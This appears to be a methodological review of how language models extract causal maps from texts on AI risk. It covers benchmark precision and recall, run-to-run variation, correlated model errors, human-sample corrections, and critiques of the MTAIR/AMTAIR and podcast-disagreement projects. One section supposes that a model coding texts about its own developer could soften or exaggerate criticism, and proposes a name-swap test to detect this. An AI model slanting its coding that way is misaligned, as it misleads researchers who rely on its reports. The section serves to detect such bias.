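Panda and colleagues offer one comparison with a human coder as evidence that the pipeline works. The pipeline's map and the coder's map of the passage about misinformation settled into the same two-step cycle, at least for the four concepts they shared. This is a lenient test, because maps with different links can produce the same cycle. The paper does not report how many links are correct.

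### How many links are correct

Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral tested the claims-first pipeline in *AI-assisted causal mapping* (2025). According to a summary by Causal Map (2025), they used interviews from an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme that expert analysts had already coded by hand. They gave GPT-4 three of the sources, which contained 163 statements on about 15 pages. Human raters then checked whether each extracted link had the right cause and effect, reflected a causal claim in the text, avoided hypotheticals and ran in the right direction.

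Without a list of concepts, GPT-4 produced 180 links, and 84% of them got full marks on all four points. For a second run, Powell and Cabral supplied 29 general labels from the experts' coding, according to Causal Map's *Can AI accurately map causal claims* (2026), and GPT-4 produced 172 links, of which 87% got full marks. That is about 151 correct links without the list and 150 with it, so the list reduced the number of faulty links but didn't help GPT-4 find more correct ones.

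These figures measure precision. Powell and Cabral could only approximate recall, because nobody has a complete list of the claims in a text, and one coder may divide a passage into more claims than another. They compared totals and found that GPT-4 produced roughly as many links as the experts. Similar totals don't establish high recall, although Causal Map describes the result that way. If GPT-4 and the experts each found 170 valid links and had only 100 in common, GPT-4 would have missed 70 of the experts' links.

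Powell and Cabral also compared simplified maps of the most frequent concepts and links, which were broadly similar. GPT-4 tended to write "received training" where the experts wrote "increased knowledge". Causal Map considers both reasonable, but people can attend training and learn nothing. The equivalent in a text on AI risk would be to treat "more safety testing" and "safer models" as interchangeable, although people disagree about whether the first leads to the second.

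The sample was small, the rating was informal, and Causal Map describes the interviews as relatively easy to code. The company now calls GPT-4 outdated. In July 2026 it compared six newer models using an interview about a policy programme, a strategy document about the same programme, and an interview about loneliness. Claude, Anthropic's model, ran the experiments in a day under Powell's direction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every link.

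| Model | Links | Good | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 250 | 70% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 81% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 84% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 154 | 58% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 108 | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 27% | 36% |

The remaining links were flawed but not wrong. The last three models coded only two of the texts, so their totals aren't comparable with those of the first three. The percentages are more useful for comparing models than for measuring accuracy, because the judge's ratings were about 20 points higher than those of a person who checked 60 of the links.

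The most accurate models found the fewest links. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 59 good links, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 175 from the same texts. The best compromise was for Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose links and Gemini 3.1 Pro to delete those it judged wrong, which left 153 good links and 12 wrong ones. For maps of AI-risk beliefs, this is probably better than using a cautious model alone, because readers can check a wrong link against its quotation but have no quotation to alert them to a missing link, which may be the crux.

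Causal Map nearly overlooked a cause of missing links. Some of its instructions told the model to skip any link whose cause and effect sounded alike, since such links are often uninformative. When the researchers replaced this rule with a request to say what happened and to whom, the number of good links from Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 105 to 149, and the error rate stayed the same. The old rule could also have removed informative claims such as "competition between states intensifies competition between labs". None of the company's measures had revealed the loss, because they counted only the bad links that the model included.

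### Reconstructing an author's diagram

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, by Ryan Saklad and colleagues, introduces ReCITE, a much harder benchmark that does measure recall. The researchers collected 292 academic papers that each contained a causal diagram of its subject. They removed the diagrams and explicit references to them, then asked language models to reconstruct each diagram from the text, telling them only how many concepts to use. The papers average about 40,000 characters, and the diagrams average 25 concepts and 37 links.

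The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the ten models, with an average F1 of 0.535. GPT 5.2 got 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.501. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came last with 0.295.

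For links alone, Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.305. These would give an F1 of about 0.45, so the overall score must also include how well the model identified concepts. The precision looks high because a link counted as valid if either the diagram or the text supported it. Across models, 85–90% of the links had some support in the text, but only 17–33% matched a link in the authors' diagram. When a model found one of the authors' links, it almost never reversed the direction.

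One of the papers is about rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains. Its text describes land and climate as the fundamental conditions for farming, and its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output. Rainfall appeared in DeepSeek R1's reasoning, but its map left out both rainfall and sunshine. The map also linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added a link from flexible loans to cash crops.

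Saklad and colleagues also gave the models the names of all the concepts. Claude Opus 4.5 then had an F1 of 0.551 for links, and the researchers concluded that working out the causal relationships is the main difficulty. However, they compared this score with an earlier F1 of 0.535 that covers both concepts and links. Recall for links alone rose from 0.305 to 0.536. The scoring method also changed, so the recall figures aren't strictly comparable either, but the names may have helped more than the researchers suggest.

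### Why the results differ

GPT-4 in Powell and Cabral's study and Claude Opus 4.5 on ReCITE had similar precision, around 85%, even though GPT-4 seems to do well and Claude badly. The big difference is in recall, which Powell and Cabral couldn't measure properly. They also asked less of GPT-4, which had to find claims that people had stated in short passages. The models on ReCITE had to infer which relationships the authors would include in a diagram of a whole system.

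Some of those relationships aren't in the text, because about 12% of the concepts in the diagrams appear nowhere in the accompanying papers, even indirectly. F1 was about half as high for the least explicit papers as for the most explicit ones. A low ReCITE score therefore partly reflects a failure to guess missing concepts, but a political scientist coding a speech would not want a model to add concepts the speaker never mentioned. But the models struggled even on the most explicit papers, and the omission of rainfall and sunshine was an ordinary oversight.

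Other tests support this explanation, because they give the same models both kinds of task. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports on 24 tests in which a model turns simple causal sentences into a map. The concepts are nonsense words, so the model can't rely on what it knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all 24, and the weakest of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 83%. Another three tests describe a real situation, such as a pandemic, and require the map to include the relationships that experts consider essential. No model passed more than one of these.

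In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran the same tests on more models. GPT-5.1 passed 23 of the 24 tests with simple sentences but none of the three about real situations. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, also passed 23 of the simple tests, and two of the three about real situations. Three tests are too few to rank models, but nearly all the models did much better on the simple sentences. Leitch also found that models had particular trouble when the text left out the middle concept in a causal chain. This is a problem for mapping forum posts on AI risk, whose authors often skip steps.

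The type of text can matter more than the age of the model. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports an F1 above 0.85 for GPT-4 on short artificial texts without distracting material, far above what the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on real papers. A project on AI risk should therefore expect roughly Powell and Cabral's precision on testimony that states its claims plainly, and something closer to ReCITE's recall on long essays that leave much of the argument implicit.

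### Links from the model's own knowledge

Two models released in 2026 scored higher than the best model in ReCITE, but on an easier task. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, gave models thousands of posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey, together with a fixed list of concepts. They compared the resulting maps with a reference map based on official reports. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.71 for Irma and 0.66 for Harvey. Grok 4.3, which could also search social media, had 0.75 and 0.71. The fixed list raises these scores by making the concepts easy to identify. Recall for links alone was between 0.37 and 0.57.

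Jeong and colleagues then repeated the experiment with search turned off and with posts that contained no useful information about the hurricanes. GPT-5.5 still had an F1 of 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey. Grok 4.3 had 0.54 for Irma and declined to draw a map for Harvey. GPT-5.5's precision for Irma was perfect, meaning that every link it gave was in the reference map. The posts supported none of those links, so they came from the model's existing knowledge of hurricanes.

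The same could happen with AI risk. The standard arguments probably appear many times in language models' training data, so a model might add to Speaker B's map the missing judgement that rivalry between states endangers everyone. Comparing the map with an expert's account of AI risk would make this addition look correct, so researchers should check links only against the speaker's own text. They can also repeat Jeong and colleagues' test by giving the model a text by the same speaker on an unrelated subject and counting the links about AI in the resulting map.

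None of these tests is more recent than July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Those models may well score higher, but Metcalf and Schoenberg found that the newest and most expensive models were not consistently the best. Causal Map's newer Gemini models were more accurate but left out much more.

### From a map to text and back

Kosko's team has also tested what happens to a map when a language model writes it out as prose. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2025) starts with a map of the causes of clinical depression that has 14 concepts and 180 links, all positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the map in words and then drew a new map from the description alone. The first description was 824 words long and stilted, but the map drawn from it had 178 links. The model then rewrote the description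 to sound more natural, which shortened it to 602 words, and the map drawn from this version had only 89 links.

Three concepts also turned into their opposites. For example, "loss of appetite" became "appetite", and its link to fatigue changed from plus to minus. Such reversals are harmless if the signs of all the affected links change too, as in the earlier example of "safety testing" and "lack of safety testing". But they made 27 of the 89 links negative, and anyone comparing the two maps by sign alone would see disagreements that don't exist.

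Panda and colleagues conclude that the weak links vanished and the strong ones survived, which is true of most links, but their figures contain exceptions. In a smaller map of six of the concepts, the links from depressive mood to feelings of worthlessness (0.7) and to self-criticism (0.8) disappeared, while a weaker link from fatigue to self-criticism (0.5) survived. Length may matter as much as style. For the six-concept map and a third map, about coeliac disease, the natural version was longer than the stilted one, and rewriting removed no further links.

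The experiment starts from maps rather than speeches, so it is only indirect evidence about real arguments. Still, it suggests that speakers who hedge could be misrepresented. Suppose Speaker A had said that licensing "might push a little work to secretive developers". A model that sets strengths by the wording would make this link weak, and a rewritten version of the speech might leave it out. That would leave only the path on which licensing slows competition, and A would appear to support licensing without reservation. A speaker who had made the same point bluntly would keep both paths.

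A weak link may also be the most important one in an argument about catastrophe. A speaker who says that misalignment "may" cause human extinction could mean that this is unlikely but would be the worst possible outcome. Kosko's maps have one number for each link, so a low strength could mean that the effect is improbable, that it is small or that the speaker is unsure. A simulation treats all three as a small effect, so it would represent an unlikely extinction as a minor harm.

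Researchers can avoid some of this by extracting links from the original text instead of a summary, even when the document is long. They can also have the model copy words such as "might" and "a little" into a separate column and leave a link's strength blank unless the speaker states it.

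## Checking a language model as a coder

If ten people share the coding of 1,000 speeches, each makes their own mistakes, and some of these cancel out. A language model that codes all 1,000 can repeat one mistake throughout. If it never draws an arrow for remarks like "who test less", the maps could show a false consensus in favour of licensing. So besides knowing that about 85% of a model's links are correct, researchers need to know which links it gets wrong and whether the errors affect some speakers more than others.

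### Links supplied from training data

The best evidence that models add links from their own knowledge is a test in which Jeong and colleagues used posts with no useful information about the hurricanes. GPT-5.5 still drew a map for both Irma and Harvey. All of its links for Irma matched the reference map, but fewer than half of those for Harvey did, so its background knowledge was a poor guide to Harvey.

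That study concerns knowledge of events, but knowledge of authors could have a similar effect, probably strongest for famous ones. If a well-known researcher has often warned about secretive developers, a model might add that warning to a speech that doesn't mention them. The researcher's map would then look fuller and more consistent over time than the speeches justify. The model would have no such knowledge to add when coding a speech by an unknown civil servant.

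A model can also add familiar arguments to a map, whoever wrote the document. This would make people's views look more alike, and would most distort the maps of people who hold an unusual view for unusual reasons.

### Prompts, runs and versions

Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025), in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, point out that AI tools given the same material produce different causal diagrams across platforms, versions and runs. They may define the concepts differently or emphasise different links. In Jeong and colleagues' ten runs on informative posts, GPT-5.5's precision on links for Harvey averaged 0.66, give or take 0.13, so 0.53 in one run and 0.79 in another wouldn't have been surprising. The researchers had supplied the list of concepts, which removes one source of variation.

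A measure of how much the runs differ has to account for the plus and minus signs on a causal map's arrows. Liu and colleagues tested nine similarity measures and found that each captures a different aspect. One compares the concepts in two maps and the neighbours of each concept, but ignores the labels on the arrows, including the signs. If licensing reduced accidents in one run's map and increased them in another's, the two maps could still score as identical on this measure.

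If a researcher codes speeches from 2025 with one version of a language model and speeches from 2026 with the next, a difference between the versions can look like a change in the speakers' beliefs. Recoding some of the 2025 speeches with the new version would show whether the two versions code differently.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, with at least five different prompts for each task. They then compared groups of texts, once using the human codes and once using each model's codes. In 94% of the cases where the human codes showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports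 only the one with the most interesting result could therefore find a difference that the human codes don't show.

Baumann and colleagues also report that the style of the prompt (how detailed it was and whether it included examples) hardly helped to predict wrong conclusions. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation that their analysis explained. Wording may still matter, because the analysis held the accuracy of the coding constant, and a better prompt may work by making the coding more accurate.

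Researchers who improve a prompt by trial and error should test it on texts that they didn't use to improve it. Otherwise, the prompt can look good because it fits the peculiarities of the practice texts. Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) tested their prompt this way in a study of whether authors implicitly treat Bayesian models of the mind as descriptions of what brains do or only as useful mathematics. Experts coded a reference set, a search procedure looked for one prompt that worked for three language models, and the researchers scored the final prompt on texts they had held back.

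### Why agreement between models proves little

Having three models code the same text and trusting the answers they agree on works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each model answers the question "does the speaker claim this?" correctly 80% of the time. With independent errors, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and about 1.5% of their unanimous answers will be wrong.

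Now suppose all three models make half of their errors by reading the same familiar arguments into the same passages. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but all three are now wrong together about 10% of the time, and about 14% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Comparing the models' answers can't show which of these situations applies, because the models also agree when they share an error.

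Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so some shared errors are likely. In the test with uninformative posts, both GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 drew links for Irma, and most or all of each model's links appeared in the same reference map. Baumann and colleagues found that, for several models and tasks, the models' codes led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same accuracy. This suggests that the errors follow a pattern, but the pattern may differ between models.

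The same difficulty arises when one model judges another's work. In Causal Map's comparison of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every link, including its own, and three of the four Gemini models did much better than the two Claude models. Those three may have been better coders, but a judge that misreads a sentence in the same way as the coder will approve the coder's mistake.

Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word, and a researcher can get almost perfect agreement between runs by setting it to zero. Combining many runs removes some random variation but not consistent errors. For example, GPT-5.5 drew unsupported links for Irma in all ten runs.

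### Texts about AI and its developers

A model that codes texts on AI risk often has to code claims about its own developer. Developers train their models in how to discuss AI, and a model could learn to soften criticism of the company or of AI in general. It could also exaggerate such criticism so that its coding looks impartial. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues tested for this, so researchers should check for these possible biases in their own projects.

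Researchers can test whether a language model favours its own developer by swapping company names. For example, they can take the sentence "Anthropic's hurried releases make accidents more likely", make a copy in which OpenAI replaces Anthropic, and have a model from each company code both versions. If Claude tends to omit the causal link only when the sentence blames Anthropic, and GPT only when it blames OpenAI, each model is favouring its own developer. If both omit it for the same company, they are more likely to be relying on something they learned about that company. The test needs dozens of passages and several runs of each.

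### The CSET and MIT validation

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to use a language model to classify more than 950 documents about AI by the risks, industries and other subjects they cover. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the team from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

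It was right to compare the models with people before starting, but six documents are very few. If a model makes a particular mistake in one document out of ten, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that a random sample of six won't contain it. A small sample is better at exposing mistakes that affect most documents.

Even so, a widespread mistake affected one of the main findings. CSET's summary lists "governance failure" first among the risks the documents cover most. One version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not interpret this category accurately enough to support that conclusion. The initiative's current page still includes governance failure among the most covered risks, but cautions that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains language about governance. Nearly every law on AI contains such language, whether or not it discusses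 how governance might fail.

In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an extension to more than 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says systematic validation is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime, and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative. Most of the documents are American, so the results don't represent AI governance worldwide.

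The project classified documents by topic and did not code their causal claims. If a bill says licensing prevents accidents and a report says licensing causes them, a topic classifier should label both as covering accident risk. So even perfect agreement between Claude and the six reviewers would not show that Claude can tell who thinks licensing helps. A validation for causal maps has to compare the causal links and their signs.

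### How coding errors distort comparisons

Most projects code texts to compare groups, and a fairly accurate coder can still get the comparison wrong. Suppose a researcher collects 500 essays by AI company staff and 500 by campaigners, and 30% of the essays in each group claim that licensing reduces accidents. A model identifies all of these essays correctly, but it also wrongly codes the claim as present in 5% of the remaining company essays and 20% of the remaining campaigners' essays, because campaigners often make it elsewhere. The model's coding would show the claim in 33.5% of company essays and 44% of campaigners' essays. That difference is statistically significant, although the real difference is zero and the model coded 91% of the essays correctly.

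Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar problem in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. When labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of samples, contained it in only 40%.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They tested 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Its codes showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human codes showed none, missed 32% of the differences that the human codes showed, and reversed another 4%. Choosing conclusions at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time, so the model's codes were informative, but not reliable enough to settle a question alone.

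The risk depended heavily on the task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology, which is closer to mapping beliefs about AI. Agreement among human coders didn't predict the risk, so a model can be unsafe to use even on a task where people agree perfectly.

The stronger models released since GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes. In Baumann and colleagues' data, higher accuracy generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, half the comparisons gave wrong conclusions even though accuracy was about 93%. A comparison depends on whether the remaining errors fall equally on the two groups being compared, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

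### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

Researchers can correct for a model's errors if people also code a random sample of the documents. Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning. It gives each document a corrected value. For a document that only the model coded, this is simply the model's prediction. For a document that a person also coded, it is:

corrected value = model's prediction + (human code − model's prediction) / π

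Here π is the probability that the document was in the human sample. Dividing by π makes each error in the sample stand for similar errors in documents nobody checked.

Suppose a model codes 1,000 essays and finds the claim that licensing reduces accidents in 400 of them. The researcher draws 100 essays at random, so π is 0.1, and a person codes them without seeing the model's answers:

| | Person finds the claim | Person doesn't find it |
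|---|---|---|
| Model finds the claim | 30 | 12 |
| Model doesn't find it | 2 | 56 |

The correct code is 1 if an essay makes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The 12 essays that the model wrongly coded as making the claim each get a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The two essays in which it missed the claim each get 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1 = 10. All the other essays keep the model's code. Correcting the wrongly coded claims lowers the original total of 400 by 120, and correcting the missed claims raises it by 20, which leaves 300. The corrected estimate is that 30% of the essays make the claim, down from 40%.

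The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The 100 human codes alone would have given an estimate of 32%, with a margin of about nine points. The model's codes have therefore made the estimate somewhat more precise, without adding their bias to it. (In the full method, Egami and colleagues also use the human codes to train a second model that improves on the language model's predictions. The example skips this step.)

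The method also works on real texts. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a language model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was nine percentage points off, and the confidence interval almost never contained the true share. With 100 human labels, the correction removed nearly all the bias, and the interval contained the true share 96% of the time. When the model was poor, however, the corrected estimate was hardly more precise than one based on the human labels alone. On a test of toxic language, where the model was 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with only the human labels.

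Baumann and colleagues also found that corrections of this kind greatly reduced false differences but caused researchers to miss more real ones. The share missed rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model codes. On average, using 1,000 human codes and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Someone who can afford to have people code 1,000 documents may not need the model for a simple comparison.

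The correction also requires a random sample, since documents picked because they looked suspicious would exaggerate the error rate. To compare company staff with campaigners, the researcher needs enough human-coded essays from each group. The human codes also have to be right, because the correction will not remove a mistake that the coders share with the model, such as reading a familiar argument into an essay that does not make it.

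For causal maps, the human coders should draw a complete map of each sampled document, and the researcher should apply the correction to the result of interest. If the question is how many speakers' maps favour licensing, the researcher should apply it to whether each map favours licensing, because one wrong link can reverse that. With the correction, the researcher can estimate that 30% of speakers hold a belief, but can't identify those speakers or fix any one speaker's map. A map that has to be right about a particular person still needs a careful reader.

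### Checks on individual maps

Quotation matching is the easiest check, but a person still has to check whether each quotation supports its link. Neither step can find claims the model missed.

To test whether an author's reputation affects the map, the researcher can remove the author's name or replace it with someone else's. The researcher should have the model code each version about ten times, since a difference between two single maps may be chance. If a link appears in nine of ten maps with the real name but only two of ten without it, the name is probably responsible. The check can miss this effect if the model recognises a famous essay from its wording. It also can't detect familiar arguments that the model adds regardless of whose name is on the text.

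Reversing a claim in the text can show whether the model is coding the text or the usual argument. Speaker A said that licensing would slow competition but would also push work to secretive developers. The researcher changes this to "Licensing would speed up competition, and it would also push work to secretive developers." The link from licensing to competition should change from minus to plus, and every other link should stay the same. If that link stays negative, the model has coded the usual argument instead of the text. The researcher can also delete the sentence, which should remove both of its links from licensing.

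An altered text can be awkward, and a model may treat the strange claim as a mistake and correct it. Human coders might do the same, so a few of them should code the altered texts too. The check also covers only the sentences the researcher thought to change. Giving the model a text on an unrelated subject, as in the hurricane test, can reveal links it invents from nothing, but not what it adds when a text contains half of a familiar argument. Grok 4.3 passed that test for Harvey but not for Irma, so passing on one subject doesn't guarantee passing on another.

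Blind human coding is the best way to find missing links. A person maps a random sample of whole documents without seeing the model's maps, because Coutts's workshop showed that people approve links they wouldn't have drawn themselves. The sample has to be of documents, because a sample of the model's links contains none of the claims it missed. This check detects missing links, wrong signs and wrong merges, and supplies the data for the correction. It can overlook rare errors, and it can't detect errors that the human coders share with the model. Using some coders from outside the AI-risk community would make shared errors less likely.

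The author of a text can settle questions that no other reader can, such as what "that" refers to when Speaker B says licensing "does nothing about that". But authors may also approve a plausible link that they never stated, or revise an old argument to match what they think now. To find out how carefully an author is checking, the researcher can add a few links that the text clearly doesn't support, and tell the author beforehand that the map contains some deliberate errors. An author who accepts several of them has probably not checked the rest closely either. It also helps to ask the author about the likely crux before showing them the map. An official who says, unprompted, that slower releases mean fewer accidents gives better evidence for that link than one who approves it after seeing it on the map.

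## Existing maps of AI-risk arguments

Several projects map arguments about AI risk, though none of those below has carried out all of these checks. Some try to recover an author's reasoning from a text. Others build their own structure and ask people to add probabilities, or ask people whether they agree with a list of statements.

### From MTAIR to AMTAIR

David Manheim and colleagues built the earliest of these maps by hand in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which they reported in 2022. Meyer (2025) set out to automate this work in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes how the MTAIR team broke published arguments into separate claims, consulted experts and built a Bayesian network, which gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes.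 The probabilities came from expert interviews, published estimates and the team's interpretation of words such as "likely".

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of MTAIR's main sources, estimates the chance that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. MTAIR used this argument for its "inside view", an estimate reached by reasoning through each step, and combined it with "outside views", such as forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The final probability was therefore the model builders' estimate, not Carlsmith's.

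Meyer estimates that each argument took experts 200 to 400 hours to formalise. The figure is rough, since a later chapter says converting Carlsmith's argument by hand might take days.

The automated version, AMTAIR, uses a language model in two stages, described in the chapter *AMTAIR*. In the first, the model lists the concepts in a document, with each cause indented beneath its effect. Software turns this outline into questions, such as how likely developers are to deploy an AI system if they have strong incentives and the system deceives them. In the second stage, the model answers each question with a probability. A person can correct the structure before the model adds any probabilities.

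Meyer turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 concepts and 29 links, which needed answers to more than 100 questions. Carlsmith's argument has only six premises, so most of these answers had to come from elsewhere. According to Meyer, the model used Carlsmith's estimates when it could find them and otherwise inferred reasonable values. For example, it put the chance of deployment at 90% with strong incentives and deception, and at 75% with strong incentives alone. The network stores these inferred values in the same form as Carlsmith's own estimates, so each number should have a quotation or a label saying that the model supplied it.

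The two-stage method doesn't solve the older problems of loops and merging. The instructions require the model to capture feedback loops but also to produce a diagram without any, so the diagram can't show how a race between developers reinforces itself. They also require consistent names within a document, but AMTAIR builds a separate network for each text, so anyone who compares two authors still has to decide which of their concepts match.

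### What happened to Carlsmith's numbers

Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives the overall risk of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put this at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The main text of *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65 beside a total of 5%, but these numbers multiply to 6.4%. Its footnotes give different numbers, which multiply to 4.5%. The table compares the footnotes with Carlsmith's premises and with a set of numbers that multiply to about 5%.

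| Carlsmith's premise | Thesis footnotes | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | missing | 0.80 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No separate premise: developers deploy misaligned systems | 0.70 | none |
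| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5. This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The main text lists the same six numbers as the right-hand column in a different order, except that one 0.40 has become 0.50. The footnotes match the column except that they have 0.70 instead of 0.80. The simplest explanation is that both lists are faulty copies of the numbers in that column, which are almost certainly Carlsmith's own.

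The wrong labels matter more than the wrong total. The main text gives 0.95 to "AI systems pursuing objectives in the world" and only 0.65 to "catastrophic outcomes", but in the footnotes 0.95 is the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone who relied on the main text to find a crux might try to persuade Carlsmith that losing control of the future would be a disaster, which Carlsmith already thinks.

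Meyer credits the main-text list to the MTAIR model, so the mistake may have started there. According to a footnote, Carlsmith's paper exists in several versions with slightly different estimates. But the 2022 update doubled the total, so it can't explain a list that is still presented as giving 5%.

The network itself contains another error. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and a probability of 0.95 that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Together these imply a risk of about 20%, but the network lists 5%. The 0.208 equals 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, the probability that the first three premises in the right-hand column are all true. Disempowerment requires the first five, which have a joint probability of 0.054.

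A practice example in *AMTAIR* has a similar fault. In the example, it rains 20% of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler should run 32.2% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.40), but *AMTAIR* gives 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass. *AMTAIR* calls the example coherent partly because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, but swapped numbers can pass that test. Recalculating every total from the probabilities it depends on would catch both errors.

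Meyer also uses the model to evaluate a hypothetical policy that would require developers to obtain a safety certificate before deployment. The policy might lower the chance that they deploy a misaligned system from 0.70 to between 0.10 and 0.20, which would cut the overall risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. Meyer attributes the 0.70 to Carlsmith's original model, but that figure doesn't correspond to any of the six premises. The effectiveness of certification is also an assumption. The result therefore doesn't show whether Carlsmith would support the policy.

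To check the extraction, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently mapped a paper on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. The thesis reports near-perfect agreement on the main concepts and their relationships but gives no score. Some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The thesis leaves full validation to future work. It suggests that AMTAIR might be useful at 70–80% structural accuracy, but no test has shown that it reaches that level.

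### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

In a larger project, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the statements on which speakers disagree, without using probabilities. They analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The September 2026 version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, in which they found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

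Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised an interview guest's views and then extracted arguments from the agreed summary. At each step a third model, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and decided the final version. The models classified premises as facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or evaluations. Causal claims made up 28.4% of the premises, so a causal map of the same interviews would leave out most of the premises the guests gave for their conclusions.

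About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models inferred. The models inferred nearly a third of the causal premises and over 40% of the evaluations. Koçak and colleagues include these premises because speakers seldom state what seems obvious to them, but a language model may fill the gaps with familiar arguments. The paper labels each premise as explicit or implicit, so readers can repeat the analysis with only the explicit ones.

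The comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shows how the method works. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The models found seven disagreements and classed three as roots, meaning that they don't depend on any of the others:

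- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones
- whether countermeasures will emerge, as they have for earlier technologies, when a first failure might be final

The first root isn't clearly a disagreement. LeCun says that superintelligence will emerge gradually, and the comparison sets this against Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The same person could believe both, but the method is supposed to count only incompatible claims. Four of the other disagreements in this comparison depend on this one. The other two roots are more convincing, and both depend on Yampolskiy's point that humanity would get no second chance.

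Koçak and colleagues applied this comparison to every pair of optimistic and pessimistic arguments in three debates. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs, and 26% on human relationships. Many people who sound like opponents in the last two debates could therefore accept each other's conclusions.

The next table shows the share of disagreements that concerned each kind of premise, with that kind's share of all premises in brackets. The two numbers would match if people disagreed equally often about every kind.

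| Debate | Causal | Forecast | Factual | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
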